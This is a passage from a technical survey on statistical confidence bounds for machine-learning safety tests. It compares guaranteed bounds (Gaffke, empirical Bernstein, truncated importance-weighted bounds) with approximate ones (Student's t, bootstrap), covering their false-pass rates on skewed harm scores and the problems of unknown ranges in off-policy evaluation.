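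The guaranteed version needed the most trajectories on all three problems, but the amounts weren't unreasonable. The gridworld plots extend to 1,400 trajectories and the marketing plots to 3,000. Conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical guarantee, needed more trajectories than the gridworld plot covers to make a single change. The marketing curves average only 10 trials, against 100 for the other two problems, so small differences between them mean little.

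Even a guaranteed bound can be practical for a company with a lot of traffic. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives a marketing example with 100,000 trajectories. The existing policy had an observed click rate of 0.00432. The guaranteed 95 percent lower bound for a new, unused policy was 0.00447, and its actual rate was about 0.00496. The bound therefore certified about a quarter of the actual improvement.

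Gaffke's bound suits this kind of test unusually well. For a lower bound, the extra score it adds to the sample is the bottom of the range instead of the top. Thomas and colleagues rescaled their returns to be nonnegative, so the extra score would be 0, and the very large values that importance weighting produces would need no ceiling.

### Reducing the noise in the measurements

Less noisy measurements also reduce the amount of data needed. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reduces the noise in importance-weighted returns, which vary widely because most trajectories get a weight near zero and a few get a very large one.

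The paper's first method, model-based bootstrapping, is a percentile bootstrap that uses a different estimate of the new policy's return. For each resample of the recorded trajectories, it fits a model that predicts what happens after each action, runs the new policy in that model, and records the average return.

Its second method, weighted doubly robust bootstrapping, keeps the importance weights but uses the fitted model to predict part of each return. The weights then apply only to the part the model doesn't predict, which removes much of the noise.

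The experiments used Mountain Car and CliffWorld, in which a moving point has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. On both problems, the two new methods needed less data to approach the true value than bootstrapping the importance-weighted returns alone, as long as the model was of the right type.

With a model deliberately chosen to be the wrong type for CliffWorld, the model-based bound settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't correct it. That error was on the safe side, but a model that is wrong in the other direction would make a bad policy look good. The wrong model also hurt the doubly robust method, which did worse than a weighted method without any model until the data set was fairly large.

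All the methods in these experiments use the bootstrap, so the experiments don't measure how much extra data a guarantee requires. The paper states that bootstrapping can improve data efficiency "by an order of magnitude over concentration inequalities", but cites the 2015 work for that result. It recommends guaranteed methods to anyone who has enough data for them.

Some of the advantage of approximate methods comes from the low-noise estimates they can use, rather than from the bound itself. Guaranteed bounds work on an average of independent, unbiased measurements. Neither the return in a simulated environment fitted to all the trajectories nor the weighted doubly robust estimate is an average of that kind. A team that insists on a guarantee therefore has to give up these estimates, or fit the model on separate data and use it in a form that keeps each measurement unbiased. The same restriction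 applies to Gaffke's bound.

### One method with two guarantees

More recently, *SNPL* compared a guaranteed and an approximate version of the same method, using data from a randomized trial at a large technology company that wanted to decide which users should receive text messages. The method had to pick, from 2,949 policies, one that would raise user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than half. It was allowed a 10 percent chance of error. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from about 13,000 observations, ran 300 simulations, and counted how often the method returned something other than the existing policy.

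The approximate version did so in about 90 percent of runs with 1,000 observations. The guaranteed version reached roughly 80 percent with 8,000 observations and 99 percent with 12,000. The guaranteed version therefore needed about ten times as much data.

This difference reflects more than the choice of bound, because the two versions differ in three ways. First, the guaranteed version uses empirical Bernstein, while the approximate one uses a normal approximation. Second, the approximate version uses a regression model to remove noise from the measurements, while the guaranteed one uses plain inverse weighting. Third, when several policies and constraints are checked together, the guaranteed version divides its error allowance among them, while the approximate one accounts for the tendency of similar policies to fail together and so wastes less of the allowance.

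The bound still explains part of the difference. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but weighting them by the 50 percent chance of treatment and comparing with the old policy widens the range to 4. Even for a single policy and a single constraint, the range term of this version of empirical Bernstein is then about 0.03 at 1,000 observations, which is large when the aim is to detect small changes in retention. Gaffke's bound would reduce that penalty considerably, but it couldn't simply replace the formula. SNPL adds random noise to its policy search, and the amount of noise depends on how far one observation can move the bound, so someone would have to work out that distance for Gaffke's bound.

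The experiment also shows how much the rest of the design matters. At 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99 percent of runs. The alternatives with a guarantee, which either split the data or corrected for all 2,949 policies, did so in at most 34 percent. But on an artificial problem with clearer differences between policies, SNPL did worse than most of its competitors. With 2,500 policies, it returned a new one in 20 percent of runs. Splitting the data did so in 51 percent of runs when a quarter of the data was used to choose the policy and the rest to test it, but in only 21 percent when three-quarters was used to choose.

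All of these experiments predate the July 2026 proof, and none includes Gaffke's bound. For the 2017 regression problem, where the measurements are plain averages, the calculation suggests that Gaffke's bound would close nearly all of the gap. The effect on SNPL and the 2015 experiments is harder to predict. Much of the gap there could remain even with a better bound, because the approximate versions also gain from less noisy estimates and, in SNPL, from a less conservative correction for multiple tests.

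## How often approximate bounds pass unsafe solutions

With Student's t, two harmless answers were enough to pass a limit of 1 percent. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten would pass that test 81 percent of the time. The same failure happens at the larger sample sizes used in practice, though less often. Its frequency depends mainly on how skewed the measurements are and on which side the rare values lie.

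### Which side the rare values are on

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2 percent of the time. A team scores 100 answers as 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless) and uses Student's t to compute a 95 percent lower bound and a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate. Each bound should be wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

The lower bound is wrong when it is above 0.02, which takes at least six harmful answers in the sample and happens 1.5 percent of the time. The upper bound is wrong when it is below 0.02, which happens whenever the sample contains no harmful answers, or 13 percent of the time. The lower bound is therefore too cautious, while the upper bound is wrong more than twice as often as it should be.

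The cause is that errors in the sample mean and the sample standard deviation are correlated. A sample with too many of the rare high scores has a mean that is too high, but its standard deviation is also large, so the margin is wide and the lower bound usually stays below the true mean. A sample that misses the rare scores has a mean that is too low and a small standard deviation, so the margin is narrowest when an upper bound requires a wide one to stay above the true mean.

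For data with rare large values, then, Student's t gives lower bounds that are too cautious and upper bounds that are too optimistic. A limit on rare, severe harm needs an upper bound, so Student's t is too optimistic there. If the rare values are low, the reverse is true. For example, Student's t gives too optimistic a lower bound on the performance of a policy that usually earns a decent return but occasionally fails catastrophically.

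The size of the error can be estimated. *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds* adjusts the multiplier in a normal-approximation bound for skew. For an upper bound, the adjusted multiplier is

z + skew·(2z² + 1) / (6√n)

where z is the usual normal value (1.645 for δ = 0.05) and skew is the skewness of the individual measurements. For a lower bound, the second term is subtracted. In a simulation with strongly right-skewed data, the adjustment nearly always raised the lower bound and brought its coverage somewhat closer to the requested 90 percent.

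The same mathematics gives the error rate of the unadjusted bound. At δ = 0.05, the rate is roughly 5 percent plus 11 percentage points times skew/√n for an upper bound, and 5 percent minus the same term for a lower bound. For the upper bound in the example above, this formula gives 12.6 percent, and the exact figure is 13.3 percent.

In the running example, with 500 scores, a skewness of 4 would give an error rate of about 7 percent for a candidate just above the limit. Adjusting for this skewness raises the multiplier from 1.65 to 1.84 and the bound from 0.067 to 0.068, the same as BCa. With a skewness of 1.1, the error rate would be about 5.5 percent. Few users would object to either rate, but the error becomes a concern when the skewness is large compared with √n.

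### What the simulations measured

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues simulated 95 percent lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution, which they chose because it has a heavy upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. They used sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 trials. Their guaranteed bound never exceeded the true mean. The error rate of Student's t was below 5 percent on small samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew. The error rate of the BCa bootstrap stayed near 5 percent throughout.

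These results don't carry over to an upper bound on harm. The gamma distribution that Thomas and colleagues used has a skewness of 1.41, so by the rough formula a t lower bound on 20 measurements is wrong about 1.5 percent of the time, which fits the conservative behavior they observed. An upper bound on the same measurements would be wrong about 8.5 percent of the time. At 2,000 measurements the error rates are 4.7 percent for the lower bound and 5.3 percent for the upper, so the direction hardly matters. Thomas and colleagues warned that the t-test's conservative behavior was "not a real guarantee" and that its error rate could exceed δ in other cases.

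Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) later simulated upper bounds in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, using uniform, beta and yes/no data. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination of distribution, sample size and confidence level. In some of these settings, Student's t upper bounds meant to have 80 percent confidence were at or above the true mean in only about 60 percent of samples. The bound was too low for right-skewed data and unnecessarily high for left-skewed data, as expected from the argument above.

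*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* repeated the exercise at δ = 0.05. The error rate of the t upper bound exceeded 5 percent on small samples from beta(1,5), a right-skewed distribution. It also exceeded 5 percent on small samples of uniform data, which are symmetric, because a few measurements can fall close together by chance, far from the mean, and produce a tiny standard deviation. With two uniform measurements, the t bound is wrong 6.8 percent of the time. This error is much milder than the one caused by skew.

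The same paper gives a counterexample to the common rule that 30 measurements are enough for Student's t. In it, the mean of 80 log-normal measurements still has a visibly skewed distribution. One such measurement has a skewness of about 6.2, so the mean of 80 has a skewness of about 0.7. By the rough formula, a 95 percent upper bound from these 80 measurements has an error rate of about 13 percent.

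Some evidence also favours Student's t. *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall* (2025) cites a study in which plain 95 percent t intervals were remarkably accurate and did better than two kinds of bootstrap interval. The paper extends a table of error formulas for two-sided intervals that Peter Hall published in 1988.

Two-sided results make the method look more accurate than it is. When the data are skewed, one end of the interval is wrong too often and the other too rarely, and the two errors largely cancel in the total. For the 20 gamma measurements, the error rates are 1.5 percent at one end and 8.5 percent at the other, which add up to the 10 percent expected of a two-sided 90 percent interval. A safety test uses only one end, so the errors can't cancel. A good record with two-sided intervals, the kind most medical research reports, is therefore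 weak evidence about an upper bound on harm.

### A sample with no harm in it

The simplest failure can be calculated exactly. Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 1 percent, δ is 0.05, and the candidate's true rate is just above 1 percent. If the team tests it on 100 cases, the chance that none shows any harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

When that happens, every score is 0, so Student's t and the percentile bootstrap both return an upper bound of 0 and the candidate passes. BCa is undefined because its acceleration formula divides zero by zero. In such cases, Learned-Miller and Thomas's code switches back to the percentile bound, which is also 0.

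So the unsafe candidate passes about 37 percent of the time, when the user asked for at most 5 percent. A candidate that does harm 2 percent of the time, twice the limit, still passes 13 percent of the time. The pass rate falls below 5 percent only when the true harm rate reaches about 3 percent, which is also the value of Gaffke's bound for 100 harmless answers.

More data lowers the false-pass rate of Student's t, but unevenly. The table gives the exact false-pass rates for a candidate whose harm rate is just above the 1 percent limit.

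| Cases tested | Most harmful cases a passing sample can contain | False-pass rate (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 200 | 0 | 13% |
| 265 | 0 | 7% |
| 266 | 1 | 25% |
| 500 | 2 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 5,000 | 39 | about 6.4% |

The rate at which the t bound passes the unsafe candidate jumps from 7 percent at 265 cases to 25 percent at 266. At 266, the t margin is just small enough for a sample with one harmful case to pass, and such samples are common. With a special rule for samples with no harmful cases, a team would still pass the unsafe candidate about 18 percent of the time at 266 cases.

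The false-pass rate depends more on the expected number of harmful cases than on the total number of cases. At 500 cases, a candidate at the limit produces five harmful ones on average, and the false-pass rate is more than double the rate the user asked for. At 1,000 cases it produces ten, and the false-pass rate is close to 5 percent. The percentile bootstrap does no better at 500 cases, because it passes the same samples as Student's t.

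For yes-or-no measurements there is little reason to accept these false passes, since the Clopper–Pearson bound is exact and just as easy to compute. But graded scores can behave in almost the same way. If nearly all answers score close to 0 and one in a hundred scores close to 1, the false-pass rates will be similar. The user may not notice that rare high scores are possible, because the samples that lead to false passes contain few or none of them. Correcting for skew has the same weakness, because the correction relies on the skewness of the sample, which is too low when the sample missed the rare values.

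### Why a larger sample is not a guarantee

The error rate in the table eventually approaches 5 percent, as the central limit theorem implies for any fixed distribution with finite variance.

A guarantee that holds for any one distribution may not hold across a whole class of distributions. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, define a method's coverage level as its lowest coverage over such a class. They show that the normal approximation and the bootstrap both have a coverage level of zero for the class of all distributions of values between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size.

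Their argument uses the zero-harm failure again, but with the distribution chosen after the sample size. For any n, there is a distribution that gives 1 with a small positive probability p and 0 otherwise, with p small enough that a sample of n is all zeros 99 percent of the time. Every resample of an all-zero sample is also all zeros, so the bootstrap interval contains only 0 and misses the true mean, p, 99 percent of the time. The same construction works for any higher percentage below 100, with a smaller p for a higher percentage or a larger sample.

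The t bound can also pass unsafe candidates when the test only has to enforce a fixed limit, not cover every tiny mean. Suppose the limit on the average harm score is 0.10, and a candidate scores 0.0999 on almost every answer and 1 on one answer in 5,000. Its true mean is 0.10008, which is unsafe. In 500 answers there is a 90 percent chance that none scores 1. All scores are then identical, so the t bound is 0.0999 and the candidate passes. With 5,000 answers this candidate would pass less often, but one that scores 0.09999 on almost every answer and 1 on one in 50,000 would still pass 90 percent of the time.

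This example is artificial, and a user might not care about a candidate that exceeds the limit by 0.00008. For candidates of this kind, a larger excess makes the rare score more likely to appear in the sample. With 500 answers, a candidate that passes more than 5 percent of the time can exceed the limit by at most about 0.005, which is small next to a limit of 0.10. In general the possible excess is about 3/n times the range of the scores, so with a limit of 0.01 and 100 cases, a candidate with three times the permitted harm can pass.

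The problem, according to Romano and Wolf, is that the error shrinks to zero for each fixed distribution but not at a common speed for all of them, so no sample size is large enough for every distribution at once. If the bootstrap resamples the t ratio instead of the mean, its error shrinks faster with n than that of the normal approximation, but its coverage level over the whole class is still zero.

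Narrowing the class of distributions solves part of this problem. *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap* (Romano and Shaikh, 2012) gives conditions under which the bootstrap's coverage approaches at least the requested level at a common speed over a large class. A user who knows that harm scores meet such conditions has much better reason to trust the bootstrap on a large sample. But someone has to check the conditions, and a guaranteed bound was meant to make such checks unnecessary. Romano and Wolf also consider this kind of convergence too weak for their purpose, because it concerns only the limit, and a user has one sample of a particular size.

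A team that uses an approximate bound therefore gives up a limit on false passes that holds for every distribution on the known range and at every sample size. The limit it gets instead holds only approximately, once the sample is large enough, and the team can't tell from the data alone whether the sample is large enough.

Approximate bounds save the most data on small samples, where their error rates are least reliable. On large samples, they have almost no advantage in width over the best guaranteed bounds. Romano and Wolf proved that no guaranteed interval can be asymptotically narrower than the normal one, and constructed a guaranteed interval that reaches this width. Gaffke's bound also reaches it.

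### False passes in complete algorithms

The calculations so far assume a candidate just above the limit. A real algorithm may rarely submit such a candidate, so its overall false-pass rate can be far below the error rate of its bound. Several studies have measured this overall rate.

In their 2015 policy-improvement experiments, Thomas and colleagues counted how often the algorithm declared a policy safe when it was worse than the initial one. With δ at 5 percent, they found no errors in the gridworld or in digital marketing. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6 percent for every version of the algorithm, including those that used Student's t and the BCa bootstrap.

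These are good results, but they are weak evidence about how reliable the bounds are. BCa was wrong about 5 percent of the time in the same paper's gamma simulation. Its false-pass rate on Mountain Car was under 0.6 percent, probably because most candidates were better than the initial policy, so a policy was usually safe even when its bound failed. All of these tests also used lower bounds on data with a long upper tail, which favours Student's t. The marketing result comes from only 10 trials. If a fifth of all trials contained an error, 10 in a row would still be error-free about 11 percent of the time.

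Other experiments have similar limits. In the 2017 regression experiment, the t version passed unsafe solutions at a rate below δ, but the measurements were differences between two normal errors, which have no skew. In the 30 repeated runs of HC-RLHF, no unsafe candidate reached the safety test.

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) tests approximate bounds under less favorable conditions. Its method chooses a cutoff on a score, such as a predicted benefit, and treats everyone above it. It uses one fifth of the data to choose cutoffs and the rest to test whether the new policy beats the existing one. The test uses a lower bound based on the normal approximation, computed from estimates in which a regression model has reduced the noise.

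The full version, CSPI-MT, can test several cutoffs on the same data. It estimates the correlations between the results for different cutoffs, simulates normal variables with the same correlations, and raises the multiplier just enough for all the bounds to hold at once. Like the approximate version of SNPL, it therefore avoids fully dividing δ among the cutoffs.

In the experiment on error rates, the treatment slightly hurt people on average, whatever their score, and the existing policy was to treat nobody. No cutoff could improve on it, so every new policy that passed was a false pass. Picking the cutoff that looked best on the data, with no safety test, led to a worse policy more than 80 percent of the time. Both versions of the new method stayed below the requested error rate at each of 20 levels between 1 and 20 percent, with 500 simulations per level. So did the 2015 algorithm with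 Student's t. (The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 in the caption of the figure.)

The approximate tests also detected real improvements. On two simulated problems, at an error rate of 5 percent, the new methods passed a better policy more than twice as often as the 2015 algorithm with Student's t. The version with a Hoeffding bound never passed a policy on either problem.

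This is the best direct evidence that a test of this kind can keep its error rate when no safe candidate exists, which is the worst case for the algorithm. The simulations did not cover the worst case for the bound, though. Their outcomes had normal noise and no rare extreme values, so skew could not raise the error rate. The new policies were also somewhat worse than the existing one rather than exactly equal to it, which made them slightly easier to reject. And 500 simulations are too few to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 6 percent.

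Cho and colleagues overstate their safety guarantee. They define it as an error limit that holds, for large samples, across every distribution that satisfies their assumptions. Those assumptions concern how people came to be treated and do not restrict the outcomes. Romano and Wolf's argument shows that a normal-approximation test cannot have such a guarantee. A treatment that gives nearly everyone the same tiny benefit but very rarely does great damage can be harmful on average and still look beneficial in almost every sample of a given size.

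Some work with approximate tests doesn't report false passes. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, train a policy on recorded data and use a bootstrap lower bound to decide when it is good enough to replace the existing controller. They acknowledge that the bootstrap's error rate may exceed δ, but defend it as a practical alternative to guaranteed bounds, which they consider too loose to use. For Mountain Car, they report the bound's average over 40 runs alongside the policy's true value. A 5 percent error rate can't be seen in that average, because the errors occur in the few runs where the bound is unusually high.

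None of these experiments included candidates with rare, severe harm and a true mean just above the limit, the case where the calculations predict the most false passes. Such an experiment would be easy to run in simulation. Until someone runs it with a complete algorithm, the low false-pass rates in the literature are evidence only about problems with mild skew, favourable skew or good candidates.

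### Small values of δ

A team worried about false passes may ask for a stricter δ, such as 0.001. With an approximate bound, this lowers the false-pass rate by less than the team expects, and sometimes not at all. The next table repeats the yes-or-no example for three values of δ, with a limit of 1 percent and a candidate just above it.

| Requested δ | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
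| 5% | 37% | 12% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

With 100 cases, δ makes no difference, because the standard deviation of an all-zero sample is 0 and a larger multiplier leaves it at 0. At 500 cases, the false-pass rate is about 2.5 times the requested one for δ = 5 percent and 40 times for δ = 0.1 percent. At 1,000 cases, Student's t looks nearly accurate for the usual δ of 5 percent, but its false-pass rate is ten times the requested one for δ = 0.1 percent.

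The central limit theorem guarantees only that the gap between the true error rate and δ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A gap of one percentage point is minor when δ is 5 percent but large relative to a δ of 0.1 percent. The correction in the skew formula grows with z², so the multiplier falls further short as δ shrinks. For the running example with a skewness of 4, the formula gives an error rate of about 1.4 times δ when δ is 5 percent and 3 times δ when δ is 0.1 percent, though the formula is less accurate that far out in the tail.

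Many tests divide δ, as the 2017 diabetes algorithm does among its candidate policies, so small values of δ are common even when the user asks for 5 percent. With ten policies, each test runs at 0.5 percent. With 500 measurements like those in the table, each unsafe policy passes 4.0 percent of the time instead of at most 0.5 percent. If all ten policies are unsafe, at least one could pass in up to 40 percent of runs.

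Dividing δ among several constraints on a single candidate does less damage. Suppose a team sets limits on ten kinds of harm and tests each at 0.5 percent. A candidate that violates one limit passes that test 4.0 percent of the time. That is eight times the test's level but still below the overall 5 percent, because a candidate must pass every test, which made dividing δ more cautious than necessary. The excess over 0.5 percent matters more if the user cares about the separate limit for each kind of harm, for instance because one is much more serious than the others and so got a strict δ.

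## What happens when the range is unknown or very large

Gaffke's bound avoids the false passes caused by rare harms only because the harm scores in those examples cannot exceed 1. Some measurements have no upper limit. A squared prediction error can be as large as the noise makes it, and a learned cost model like the one in HC-RLHF can output any number. Other measurements have a limit too high to be useful in a formula, as happens when a team evaluates a new policy using records of an old one.

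### Why every valid upper bound needs an assumption

Bahadur and Savage proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956) that no useful confidence bound on a mean can hold for all distributions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) by mixing a rare, enormous value into the data.

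Suppose the language model in the running example has a true mean score of 0.06, and scores have no upper limit. Someone proposes an upper bound U on the mean and claims 95 percent coverage for every distribution.

1. Pick any number, for instance 1,000.
2. Imagine a second model that behaves exactly like the first, except that one answer in a million scores a billion. Its true mean is about 1,000.
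3. The promise covers the second model too, so U must be at least 1,000 in at least 95 percent of the samples from it.
4. A sample of 500 answers from the second model contains no enormous score 99.95 percent of the time, and then it looks just like a sample from the first model.
5. U must therefore be at least 1,000 in at least 94.95 percent of the samples from the first model, whose true mean is 0.06.

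The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, and making the rare value even rarer and larger brings the 94.95 percent as close to 95 as we like. So U has to exceed every number at least 95 percent of the time, which only an infinite bound can do.

A bigger sample doesn't help, because the rare value could still be too rare to appear in it. A sample of a million answers, for example, would almost certainly miss a value that occurs once in a trillion. The theorem also covers procedures that decide when to stop collecting data as the data come in.

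Estimating the range from the sample doesn't help either. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, shows that no procedure can reliably put an upper limit on the variance or on the largest possible value. Setting the range to ten times the largest observed score, for example, is therefore a guess.

Knowing that the scores can't be negative is enough for a lower bound, because a rare, enormous value can only raise the true mean further above it. It isn't enough for an upper bound, since the enormous value in the proof is positive. In the version of Gaffke's interval that Ming and colleagues describe, the lower end needs only nonnegative data, while the upper end needs a known maximum. Zhu and Duchi likewise allow nonnegative measurements with no upper limit and even with infinite variance.

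### Which assumptions a user can check

Knowing the range makes an upper bound possible again, and the range can often be confirmed from the scoring code. Jain and colleagues prefer assuming a known range to making other assumptions because there are more settings where people can be certain it holds.

A known limit on the variance works too. If the standard deviation is at most σ, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives the margin

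σ·√( (1 − δ) / (δn) )

At δ = 0.05 this is about 4.4 standard errors. If the user in the running example knew that the true standard deviation was at most 0.10, the upper bound would be 0.08 and the candidate would pass, no matter how high a single score could go. But the user has observed only the sample standard deviation and, by the theorem, cannot derive a limit on the true one from it.

Thomas ran into this problem with a method by Bubeck and co-authors, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The method tolerates very long tails if the variance is known, but Thomas had to estimate the variance, and doing that with a guarantee requires knowing the range. In the gridworld experiments the resulting lower bound was never above zero, so it was useless, because the returns can't be negative.

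The last kind of assumption is about the shape of the tail. Jain and colleagues mention a guaranteed interval for users who know an upper limit on the kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from rare extreme values. If a fraction p of answers are harmful and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 1/p, however bad the harm is. So assuming a kurtosis of at most 1,000 means assuming that such harms happen at least about once in 1,000 answers. A sample of 500 can't confirm that, though a long history of similar data might make it plausible.

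### How importance weighting produces a huge range

Off-policy evaluation uses only records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. This is useful for insulin dosing or online advertising, where trying out a bad policy is dangerous or expensive.

The records show the wrong mixture of actions, so the team reweights them. For each recorded trajectory it multiplies the return (the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) by

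(probability of the first action under the new policy / its probability under the old policy) × (the same ratio for the second action) × …

with one ratio for every step. If the new policy would produce a trajectory twice as often as the old one did, that trajectory counts double. The probabilities of what the environment does in response are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the team doesn't have to know them. The average weighted return is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

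Suppose each step offers two actions, A and B. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks A with probability 0.9. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.8 and each B by 0.2.

| Steps | Largest possible weight | Weight if the old policy chose A half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 357 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 0.000000000008 |

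The average weight is exactly 1 in every row. With 20 steps, only about 2 percent of trajectories have a weight above 1, but on average they contribute 99 percent of the total weight. Trajectories with at least 18 A's contribute two-thirds of the total, and 90 percent of samples of 500 trajectories contain none of them. In those samples the weights average about a third instead of 1, so the new policy looks much worse than it is.

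The range here can be computed from the two policies, but it is too large to give a useful bound. With 500 trajectories of 20 steps, Hoeffding's margin is about 7,000 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Shrinking just the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound to 0.1 would take 11 million trajectories.

The range can also be hard to determine in realistic problems. Thomas assumed that the worst ratio occurs at every step and searched for it with a numerical optimiser, which finds only an approximate maximum. The actual weights were far smaller. In the gridworld, the largest of 500,000 weighted returns was 68, and about 70 percent were close to zero.

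### The truncated empirical Bernstein bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, removed the range from the bound by capping the weighted returns. Their method has three steps:

1. Set aside a twentieth of the weighted returns, chosen before looking at them.
2. Use this small part to predict, for each possible cap c, what lower bound the remaining data would give. Keep the c with the highest prediction.
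3. In the remaining nineteen-twentieths, replace every value above c with c, and apply empirical Bernstein with c as the range.

If Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n capped values, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Because capping can only lower the average, the bound stays valid for the original returns.

How tight the bound is depends heavily on the cap c. If c is too high, the range term dominates the bound. If c is too low, capping removes most of the average, which in this kind of data comes from a few large values.

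The cap also has to come from separate data. If it depended on the values it was applied to, they would no longer be independent and c would no longer be a fixed range. Bottou and co-authors had proposed a similar method in 2013, which sets the largest importance weights to zero, with a threshold taken from the fifth-largest weight in the same data. Thomas classes that method as approximate for this reason. Oddly, it was also looser. In every gridworld experiment that gave both methods the same kind of weighting, the guaranteed bound with the separately chosen cap was higher. (The dissertation sets aside a fifth of the data for choosing c, where the paper uses a twentieth.)

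Thomas and colleagues compared four guaranteed bounds on 100,000 trajectories from a simplified Mountain Car with 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was in the billions, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

| Method | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

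(The paper puts the largest possible value at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The last two rows correspond to about 1.5 billion, which makes no practical difference.)

The best cap was around 100, which reduced the range term to about 0.009 and gave a bound equal to four-fifths of the sample average. Because this is a single data set, it shows only how tight the bounds are, while their validity depends on the proofs.

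Anderson's lower bound doesn't use the top of the range, but it counts a small fraction of the values, the highest ones, as 0. Here those were about 430 of the 100,000 trajectories. The drop from the average of 0.191 to the bound of 0.055 means that they supplied about 70 percent of the average.

The truncated bound can also use records from several old policies, with a different cap for each, whereas Anderson's bound needs all the data to come from one policy. It remains valid even if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old policy never took, because the weighted returns then underestimate the new policy's performance on average.

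Gaffke's bound, which needs no cap here, now looks like the better choice. It also works with records from several old policies, because their weighted returns all have the same mean. The reported figures suggest the capped returns had a standard deviation of about 3. A bound with the normal margin, which Gaffke's approaches on large samples, would then be very roughly 0.17. There seems to be no published test of Gaffke's bound on importance-weighted returns.

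### Upper bounds on cost

Capping is unsafe when the constraint limits a cost, because it lowers the estimated cost that the test compares with the limit.

For example, suppose one trajectory in 1,000 has a weight of 500 and a cost of 1, and all the others have a cost of 0. The new policy's true average cost is 0.5, but with a cap of 10, the capped average is 0.01. As more data is collected, an upper bound on the capped average approaches 0.01, so the policy becomes more certain to pass a limit of 0.10, even though its true average cost is five times that limit.

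Thomas's dissertation describes a way to avoid this problem when the costs have a known range, say from 0 to 1. The method converts each cost to a safety score, 1 − cost, *before* multiplying by the weight. The weighted safety scores are nonnegative, and their true mean is 1 minus the expected cost. If L is a lower bound on that mean, then 1 − L is an upper bound on the expected cost, and capping no longer invalidates the bound.

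In the example, 999 of 1,000 trajectories have a weight of about 0.5 and a safety score of 1, and the other has a weighted safety score of 0. The average is 0.5, so the upper bound on the cost can't converge to a value below 0.5, and the policy correctly fails the test.

The order matters because subtracting the weighted cost from its very large maximum would give values that are nearly all at that maximum, with a few far below it, and no cap could help with those low values.

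Flipping the cost into a safety score before weighting also makes the estimate err toward caution when the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. The weighted safety scores are then too low on average, which makes the new policy look more harmful than it is. Weighting the costs directly would leave out any harm that action does.

However, this method can require a lot of data. Suppose no trajectory in the data shows any harm and the limit is 0.10. Each weighted safety score is then just the weight, so the test passes only if the lower confidence bound on the average weight is at least 0.9, even though the team already knows that the true average is 1. In the two-action example with a single step, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.8, and even the normal margin needs about 170 trajectories to pass. With 20 steps, the standard deviation is about 141, and the test needs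 more than 5 million trajectories. Removing the range from the formula doesn't solve this problem, because the variance of the weights still grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) lists this as a limitation of importance weighting in general.

### Taming the weights

Weighting each reward separately can reduce the noise. A reward at step 5 can't depend on what the policy does at step 6, so its weight needs only the first five ratios. Thomas's version of this estimate stays unbiased and nonnegative, so the truncated bound still applies. In the dissertation's experiments, its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times lower than that of ordinary importance weighting.

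Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. In Thomas's experiments, a per-step version combined with the BCa bootstrap gave the tightest lower bounds of all the methods.

Weighted importance sampling gives up the guarantee because its result is a single ratio, not an average of independent measurements. Its bias can also make a bad policy look better than it is. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the old policy got. With few trajectories, or very uneven weights, the estimate is still biased toward the old policy's performance. In a guide to choosing a method, Thomas therefore asks users whether they can accept a lower bound on the performance of the better of the two policies when the new one is worse.

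The risk of false passes depends on the limit. If the new policy has to match the old one, a bound on the better of the two should rarely exceed the old policy's performance, so the rate of false passes should stay near δ. If the limit allows the new policy to be 10 percent worse than the old one, the bound can clear it because of the old policy's performance, even when the new policy is 30 percent worse.

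Chandak and colleagues extended off-policy bounds from the average return to the variance of the return, for teams that also want to limit how much outcomes vary from case to case. Their method takes the weighted average of the squared returns and subtracts the square of the mean return, estimating the two factors of that square from separate halves of the data to keep the result unbiased. The sample variance of the weighted returns would not estimate the right quantity, because the weights correct only the mean. Users can choose a guaranteed interval or a bootstrap one, which Chandak and colleagues describe as approximate but often more practical.

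### When an approximate bound is the only option

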